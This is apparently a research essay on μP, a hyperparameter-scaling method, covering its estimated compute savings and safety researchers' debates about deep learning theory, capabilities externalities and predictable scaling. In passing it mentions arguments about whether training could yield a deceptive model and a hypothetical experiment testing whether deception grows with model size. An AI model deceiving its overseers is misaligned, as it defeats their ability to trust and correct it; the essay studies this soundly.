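Agreement between such estimates can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, but argues that each describes something different, including, in one case, the cost of running models.

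The next table converts possible gains from μP into the time that software progress as a whole would take to deliver them.

| One-off gain from μP | If software improves 2.7-fold a year | If it improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 days | 8 days |
| 20% | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 50% | 5 months | 9 weeks |

Even at the top of this range, μP would not be one of the main causes of progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than a factor of two in compute. By their extrapolation, two shifts account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress they could explain up to 2023. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at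 a time, to transformers. The other was a better balance between model size and amount of data.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test μP, and their method would tend to hide its effect. They tuned the learning rate for each family of models and fitted a smooth curve from model size to learning rate. Every model in the comparison therefore already had a learning rate suited to its size, which is much of what μP provides.

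Their results do give a reason not to add μP's gain to the gains from other methods. Multiplying the separate benefits of the changes they tested predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Improvements that solve overlapping problems add less when combined than they do separately. This probably applies to μP too, since normalizing queries and keys, or switching to the Muon optimizer, already provides some of the same benefit.

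Training data may matter more than methods like μP. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the change in model recipes between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, with the change in training data over the same period. They found that data contributed much more to progress, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models was unimportant. They count initialization and optimizers as part of the model recipe, so μP would fall under the smaller contribution.

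### What FLOP counts leave out

Some of μP's benefits would not appear in any of these figures. Gundlach and colleagues note that several of the changes they tested did little for efficiency but made training noticeably more stable. The same may be true of μP. Dey and colleagues warn that instability in a large model can force very costly restarts. If μP prevented one large run in ten from failing halfway through and having to start again, it would save the developer 5 per cent of its training compute on average, about as much as Cerebras gained from lower losses.

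However, no developer has published failure rates with and without μP, and μP can also increase them. The 7 per cent figure excludes the failed 16-bit attempts to train the GPT-3 model with μTransfer's settings.

μTransfer also saves time. A full-size run has to be spread over many chips, but each proxy trial fits on one, so a team can run hundreds at once. If the V100 chips used for the GPT-3 experiment reached a fifth of their peak speed, the longest trials would have taken about two days each. With 467 chips, the whole search could have finished in that time. On one chip it would have taken about a year, which puts Yang's talk about tuning GPT-3 "on a single GPU" in perspective.

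The hardest benefit to measure is more reliable research. Developers would reject fewer good ideas just because their hyperparameters were badly chosen. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of SGD, which researchers long thought was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers. Later work found only a small gap once SGD had the right hyperparameters.

If μP helps a company avoid such errors, it improves many later decisions, and the benefit could build up from year to year, whereas a lower loss on one model is a one-off gain. But any method that tunes models well at every size would have much the same effect on research, so only part of this benefit can be credited to μP.

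### A reasonable range

μP most likely increased effective compute by 5 to 20 per cent for a frontier developer in 2022 or 2023 that would otherwise have relied on inherited settings and rules of thumb. The lower figure is in line with the net gain at Cerebras. The upper figure is the 50 per cent from the GPT-3 experiment, discounted heavily because the models also differed in other ways and because large developers were learning to choose learning rates by other methods. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, a gain of 5 to 20 per cent is equivalent to between eleven days and six weeks of growth.

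For a developer that already had a good fitted formula, as some did by 2024, the saving was probably between zero and 5 per cent, most of it from tuning that took less compute. These ranges leave out any lasting benefit from more reliable experiments, which could be larger but which nobody has measured.

The weakest assumption is about how well the largest developers would have set their learning rates without μP. The Cerebras models behind the lower figure used at most 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs each, about 450,000 times less than Grok 4. Learning-rate errors under SP grow with width unless the developer corrects them, so a developer with poor rules of thumb could have lost far more than 20 per cent at Grok 4's scale. If OpenAI and its rivals already had accurate learning-rate formulas of their own in 2022, μP may have saved them almost no compute.

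## How safety researchers have read the episode

AI safety researchers have published very little about μP. They have written much more about whether a theory of deep learning would help or harm safety, but mostly without mentioning μP. The most direct discussion took place in April 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, in two posts by one author and the comments on them.

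### A sceptic changes his mind, in part

The author, who writes as LawrenceC, responded in his first post, *Quick Paper Review*, to the case Simon and colleagues had just made for a scientific theory of deep learning. He wrote that AI developers, academics and safety researchers were mostly pessimistic about such theories, but that perhaps three or four independent safety groups still had hope.

He found the practical results of theory weak, with the notable exception of rules for scaling hyperparameters, such as μP. He discounted these rules because developers could find them by experiment or derive them from toy models. He also gathered from talking to engineers that academic theories of training had not been useful for large language models. If he meant to include μP, that goes too far, since several developers have described using it to train such models.

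In the comments he compared this record with research on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Toy models of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, which separate the overlapping features. According to LawrenceC, at least one frontier lab uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production, although their mathematics is far simpler than that of Tensor Programs. He thought these toy models had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

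Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he took back part of this. He had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but on rereading the literature he saw how much Yang had built on earlier work, including that of Poole and Schoenholz on signals in random networks. That made μP part of a tradition in which results accumulate and experiments confirm predictions. He wrote that many people consider μP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, and some the only clear one. When mathematically minded newcomers asked him what to study, he used to shrug and offer a couple of tentative suggestions. He said he would now first suggest mean-field theory and Tensor Programs.

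LawrenceC kept his main reservation, which was about generalization (a network's performance on examples it has not seen). Older theorists tried to explain generalization by limiting the range of functions a network could fit. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can memorise completely random labels, so no such limit explains why the same networks do well on real data. LawrenceC had written about this period in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), and he saw nothing in the Tensor Programs literature that solved the problem. The gap matters for safety because a model's behaviour in situations unlike its training depends on how it generalizes.

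After looking up μP, one reader wrote that it might be handy for training networks, but that it was "just solving for the values of the parameters that keep activation magnitudes stable" and seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety. That description leaves out half of the method, which also keeps every layer learning as the network gets wider.

LawrenceC agreed with the reader's conclusion. He replied that μP was not relevant to safety in itself, except that it might stop people from using the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as their simplified picture of a network, and he doubted that many did. He had brought it up as evidence about theory in general. μP is evidence against people who dismiss theory for having no successes, although the shortage of other successes supports their view.

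The participants in the thread disagreed about whether theory was useful, but assumed that a useful theory would be welcome. Nobody objected that μP had made AI more dangerous by speeding up capabilities.

### The kernel picture had defenders

LawrenceC's aside about the NTK matters because some people in alignment circles had taken that picture seriously. The evidence is *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (GP stands for Gaussian process), which appeared on the Alignment Forum within months of Yang and Hu's 2020 paper.

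Forum members had been discussing work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, which suggested that training a network gives much the same result as picking one at random from all those that fit the data. If that were true, researchers could learn which solutions training favours without studying training itself. Some well-known arguments about whether training might produce a deceptive model depend on assumptions about what training favours.

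The post's author used Yang and Hu's results to argue that the picture was too simple. In the infinite-width kernel limit, the internal units never change, so a network could contain a "car detector" only if random initialization had put one there. The author rated Tensor Programs the best available theory of how networks learn features, but noted that Yang and Hu's experiments used very simple networks and that their scaling was not the one used in practice.

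One commenter objected that kernel models had closely matched real networks in published tests, so they might capture everything important, and people might be misreading the theorem. The commenter suggested that a feature might be a combination of many units, and that some combinations could change even if no single unit did. The author conceded that a few combinations do change but argued that nearly all do not.

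The commenter then moved "moderately" towards the author's view, persuaded more by an experiment than by the proof. Other researchers had compared normal training of ordinary-width networks with the solution that the kernel picture predicts. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5 per cent on handwritten digits, 13 per cent on the CIFAR photographs and 18 per cent on part of ImageNet, so the gap widened as the task got harder.

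This exchange is probably the clearest case of Tensor Programs changing how people concerned with alignment think about neural networks. The benefit was modest, since the exchange mainly removed a wrong simplification. It also came from the 2020 classification of infinite-width limits, not from the tuning method that companies adopted.

The rejected kernel, the NTK, has still been useful. Simon and colleagues list NTK-based methods for tracing a model's outputs to particular training examples, which could help an investigator find the source of an unwanted behaviour.

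### What Yang said he wanted

Yang has named safety as one of his goals. In a copy of his home page from his time at xAI, which lists papers up to *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), he describes his ultimate aim as a "Theory of Everything" for large-scale deep learning. The theory would give the optimal way to scale neural networks and an understanding of them robust enough to guide safety and alignment work.

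Safety may have been a later addition to the aims of this research. Yang and Hu presented their 2020 paper to a wider audience in Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*. They compared infinite-width limits to fluid dynamics, which treats a fluid as continuous but still predicts how real fluids, made of atoms, flow. They hoped that such limits would explain why wide networks work and suggest how to improve them.

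There has been much more progress on the scaling goal than on the safety goal. Yang's page describes ten papers and mentions no safety application for any of them. xAI itself seems to have benefited from the scaling work, since Kosson and colleagues report that configuration files for its Grok-2 model suggest the use of μP.

Yang also writes on the page that his team had finished most of the basic experiments for *Tensor Programs V* before he began writing *Tensor Programs II*, which appeared in 2020. From then on, he finished the second, third and fourth papers only to lay enough groundwork for the fifth. He had first wanted to explain feature learning, and had planned to write the fourth paper, which covers it, straight after his original one in 2019. But by 2020 he already had a tuning method and was writing the theory to support it.

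μP is an awkward example of a capabilities externality, because for most of the series better tuning was the purpose, not a side effect. The episode is therefore weak evidence that people who only want to understand neural networks will accidentally speed up capabilities, and better evidence that theory can help people who want to scale networks up.

### Does one success make safety theory more promising?

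Simon and colleagues include rigorous foundations for safety work among the things a mature theory should deliver. They are most specific about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and algorithms inside a trained network. Researchers in that field usually assume that:

- a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations;
- a feature or circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network;
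- only a few features are active on any one input;
- complicated computations are built from simpler ones.

Nobody knows exactly when these assumptions hold. If a model represented dangerous knowledge in a way that broke one of them, a tool that relied on that assumption could miss the knowledge. Simon and colleagues hope that theorists can derive the assumptions from how training works, or find out when they fail. Such a theory has to describe networks that learn features, so the limit behind μP is a better starting point than the NTK.

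In another response to their paper, *thoughts on learning mechanics*, the writer compares μP-style theories of hyperparameters with Newton's second law, which is valuable because force, mass and acceleration each mean something on their own. The writer argues that if theorists can separate the learning rate from width and predict what happens when either one changes, they have probably found the right basic quantities for describing training. This is a fair point about optimization, but it doesn't show that equally simple quantities exist for honesty or goals.

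Others have argued, without referring to μP, that safety needs theory. Jesse Hoogland works on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that can handle models in which many weight settings give the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) recalled that people needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters, and argued that AI needs the same. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a mathematical science of alignment has to connect the structure of the training data with the structure inside the model, and both with how the model generalizes.

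μP's success says little about whether such a theory is possible. Its scaling exponents are the same whether a network trains on poetry, computer code or photographs, because they come from counting how many terms add up in a layer. That is why they are so easy to use, and also why they reveal nothing about what the network has learned. A theory that linked data to behaviour could not ignore the data in this way.

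Some people who work on the theory of learning doubt that it will help much with alignment. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* (2024), kh wrote that learning theory was "unfortunately hard to make relevant to ai alignment", but added that nearly all existing alignment research had the same fault. LawrenceC saw no prospect that the programme Simon and colleagues propose would reveal the algorithms a particular network had learned, let alone allow anyone to audit that network.

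Simon and colleagues largely accept that limit. They compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and they expect people to need all three. They also argue that a theory humans can follow would help them keep some oversight of advanced AI. μP makes a physics-like theory of deep learning more credible. It is not yet clear how much such a theory would help interpretability, and sparse autoencoders suggest that a simple model of the right phenomenon can matter more than a powerful general theory.

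Imbue, the company where Simon works, gives a political reason for supporting the research. Its *learning mechanics* says that more predictable engineering will make AI systems easier to build openly and harder to monopolize. μP fits that hope because it lets a group with a small budget tune a model well. People who worry most about a few companies holding too much power would count this as a benefit to safety, but it would be a danger to those more worried about dangerous models spreading.

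### The worry that capability comes first

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme, including that decades of effort have failed and that AI will understand itself before people do. They do not discuss the objection that a working theory could speed up dangerous capabilities, and they list better performance for a given amount of compute among the theory's benefits.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made that objection in general form in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), which does not mention μP. He expects that anyone who could see in detail how a large model works would find a mess of hacks and coincidences. Researchers would have to untangle that mess to aim the system properly, and doing so would also show them how to make it more capable. Soares guesses that the first big capability gains would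 arrive before the first big alignment gains, so alignment researchers would always be catching up.

There is some evidence that insights from interpretability research influence model design. Small test tasks drawn from that research guided the design of Hyena, a 2023 alternative to attention. But Hyena has not replaced the transformer, and one example does not show how often this happens.

A commenter answered Soares with the story of the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published aerodynamic data was wrong, gathered their own and kept improving their gliders. In the commenter's account, they quickly solved steering, but only once they had a glider good enough to practise on. Some safety problems may likewise become solvable only after capabilities have advanced.

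μP fits the order of events that Soares predicted, since the gain in capability arrived within about two years of the theory and there is still little to show for safety. It does not fit his explanation. Yang did not untangle the workings of a trained model. He worked out how sums grow with width, which improved training without revealing anything about what a model is trying to do. Soares was writing about a science of artificial minds, and μP could be entirely correct without bringing that science any closer.

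Soares also doubts that a new theory would work on the first occasion when failure would be catastrophic. He points out that Newtonian mechanics passed a huge number of tests but would still send a spacecraft off course near the speed of light. μP has had a milder version of this problem. Its rules passed their first tests on transformers, but transfer then failed under some modern training recipes, and Kosson and colleagues found that one of the theory's main assumptions held only early in training. Developers could discover these errors without serious harm, because a wrong learning rate produces a worse loss and they can try again. They could not rely on a second try if they used a theory to predict whether an AI system would abuse power it had never held before.

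Soares would still like AI to become a science again, because he thinks regulators need a mature science to tell real solutions from false ones. But he wants people to first find some way to keep the science from leading to catastrophe while they don't yet know how to use it safely.

### Murfet's wager

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, has considered the same problem in his own field. In a statement of his personal views, quoted by another LessWrong user, he accepted that theory could help capabilities, since nobody fully understands why transformers improve so regularly with scale, and someone who did might be able to make them improve faster. Like Hoogland, he used the steam engine as a comparison, but he made a different point. Nobody needed thermodynamics to build the first engines, but it helped advance the technology once the machines became too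 complex to improve by tinkering.

Murfet thought that whether theory is worth the risk depends on whether trial and error alone can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If progress by trial and error will stall before AGI, theory could restart it, and theoretical research is probably harmful on balance. If trial and error will reach AGI without theory, then theory adds little danger and may be necessary for alignment. Murfet considered the second case more likely. In his view, people already seem to know enough to reach AGI but not enough to align it, so they have to accept some risk.

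Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, pointed out that the answer also depends on whether alignment needs theory. His reasoning gives four cases:

| | Capabilities can advance without new theory | Capabilities need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs new theory** | Pursue theory | Compare how much it speeds up each |
| **Alignment can advance without new theory** | Compare how much it speeds up each | Avoid theory |

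Murfet placed the world in the top left because he thought progress in capabilities had required essentially no theory, while experimental work had not yet done much for alignment. He held this view tentatively, saying that a breakthrough in theory can explain many things at once, so his answer might look foolish within six months. He also said he would reconsider if capabilities stalled, which they have not done since.

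Murfet did not discuss μP in these remarks, but it is the obvious exception to his first claim, that capabilities have needed no theory. The exception is small, because developers trained strong models before μP existed and some later did so without it. This supports the left-hand column of the table, but it is not evidence about which row is right, because μP has not been tried on any problem in alignment.

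μP's small effect also does not put a ceiling on what theory might do. Against a competent rival method, μP is worth roughly a fixed percentage of compute. Murfet had in mind a change in the scaling exponent, the number that sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows, and the benefit of such a change increases with scale. In Cerebras's formula, the part of the loss that compute can remove is proportional to f^(−0.0737), where f is the training compute. Suppose that a theorist found a way to raise the exponent to 0.08. After a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the new method would match the old one with

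10,000^(0.08/0.0737) ≈ 22,000

times the starting compute, a gain of 2.2 times. After a million-fold increase the gain would be 3.3 times. Nobody knows how to make such a change on purpose, but the example shows why a theorist could regard μP as harmless and still be careful about what to publish next.

### How much blame or credit is due

The simplest answer would be that μP was too small an advance, or too easily replaced, to matter. A one-off gain of 5 to 20 per cent in effective compute equals a few weeks of growth at the frontier, and within two years some developers had good fitted formulas for the learning rate. LawrenceC's remark that people could have found the scaling rules by experiment also supports this view.

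Yang disagrees about how easy that would have been. He writes on his home page that μP would have been hard to derive for arbitrary architectures without the general machinery of Tensor Programs. He also recommends two short, accessible derivations there as the best introduction to the subject. These positions are compatible, because a result is usually easier to derive once somebody has found it.

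The argument from replaceability holds that developers would soon have found the same rules by trial and error. If so, μP did little harm, but deep learning theory's best-known success is then weaker evidence that the theory is useful, which its supporters may not like. If μP was essential, the theory deserves the credit and some of the responsibility for the faster progress.

Small gains can also compound, so a safety researcher who excuses each contribution because it is small could approve a large combined gain. Ten independent improvements of 10 per cent each would multiply effective compute by about 2.6, though in practice the total would probably be lower because such improvements overlap.

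Researchers' intentions are a poor guide to whether their work should count as safety research. Research on human feedback helped products as well as safety, and pretraining, which developers adopted for better performance, also made models more robust to unusual inputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both safety and general capability, which does not depend on anyone's intentions.

Nobody seems to have made that measurement for μP, though the experiment would be simple to design. A team could train one model under μP and another under the standard parametrization (SP), giving the SP model enough extra compute to reach the same loss, and then compare the two on tests of honesty, resistance to misuse or ease of interpretation. If the results matched, μP would improve efficiency and affect safety only by helping to produce more capable models. That is the most likely outcome, since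 μP changes how quickly each layer learns but not the training data or the objective. A difference would mean that how a network reaches a given loss affects how safe it is.

### Would predictable scaling help safety?

The most direct safety argument for a method like μP is that it makes large models more predictable. OpenAI, which probably tuned GPT-4 with μP or something derived from it, made a version of this argument in its 2023 technical report on the model. It wrote that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training could improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment, and that accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety.

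Consistent tuning helps developers forecast a large model's capabilities, which they do by fitting a curve to the results of small models and extending it. If the large model is tuned worse than the small ones, it will fall short of the curve. If it is tuned better, it will be more capable than forecast, which is the more dangerous error. μP reduces both errors by keeping models of different widths about equally well tuned.

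Tuning a model well from the start may also prevent a later surprise, because it leaves less capability for someone to gain by retuning the model afterwards. *Tensor Programs V* reports that a retuned 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 performed comparably with a model twice its size, even if other changes contributed. Anyone who had judged the risks of that design by its 2020 version would have underestimated them.

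These benefits mostly concern the loss, which was already the easiest thing to predict. In Cerebras's experiments, models deviated from the trend by the equivalent of about a 12 per cent error in compute under SP and about 2 per cent under μP. Even the larger error is small compared with the difference in compute between one generation of frontier models and the next.

Abilities are harder to forecast than loss. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. The prediction worked well for most groups of problems. On another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise without being swayed by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend. A smoother loss curve would not have helped predict this reversal, because the loss averages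 over all text and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it.

A good forecast also helps the people who want to build the model, because a company that can predict the result of a billion-dollar training run faces less financial risk in starting it.

A more ambitious hope is that safety researchers could study a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and apply what they learn to a wide one. In 2023 Nikhil Vyas and colleagues at Harvard tested how similarly feature-learning networks of different widths behave. On a simple image task, sufficiently wide networks had the same loss curves throughout training, made the same predictions on individual test images, and had matching internal representations. A researcher who analyzed one of these networks would have learned a good deal about the wider ones.

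On ImageNet and in language modelling, however, the narrow and wide networks behaved less alike as training went on. Part of the difference was random variation from initialization, which the team could remove by averaging the outputs of several narrow networks. But the averaged networks still did worse than a single wide one, so width itself helped. The Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* likewise notes that wider models tend to perform better when networks learn features. Safety researchers worry most about abilities that appear only in the largest models, and narrow networks are least informative about those.

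μP could still be useful in more ordinary safety experiments. Suppose that researchers train a family of models to find out whether deception becomes more common with size. If they use SP and one learning rate throughout, the larger models will also be the worse tuned, and any trend will mix the effect of size with the effect of bad tuning. Simon and colleagues make the general point that hyperparameters confound scientific experiments. μP would remove much of that problem for width.

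Nobody in the LessWrong discussion named a safety study that relied on μP in this way, and if one exists, it has not become a standard example. One likely reason is that safety researchers seldom train large models from scratch. They mostly test models that companies have already trained, or fine-tune them on small datasets, and *Tensor Programs V* does not recommend μTransfer for that kind of fine-tuning. The researchers best placed to use μP for safety are therefore those inside the companies that train the largest models, and these companies publish little about how they train them.
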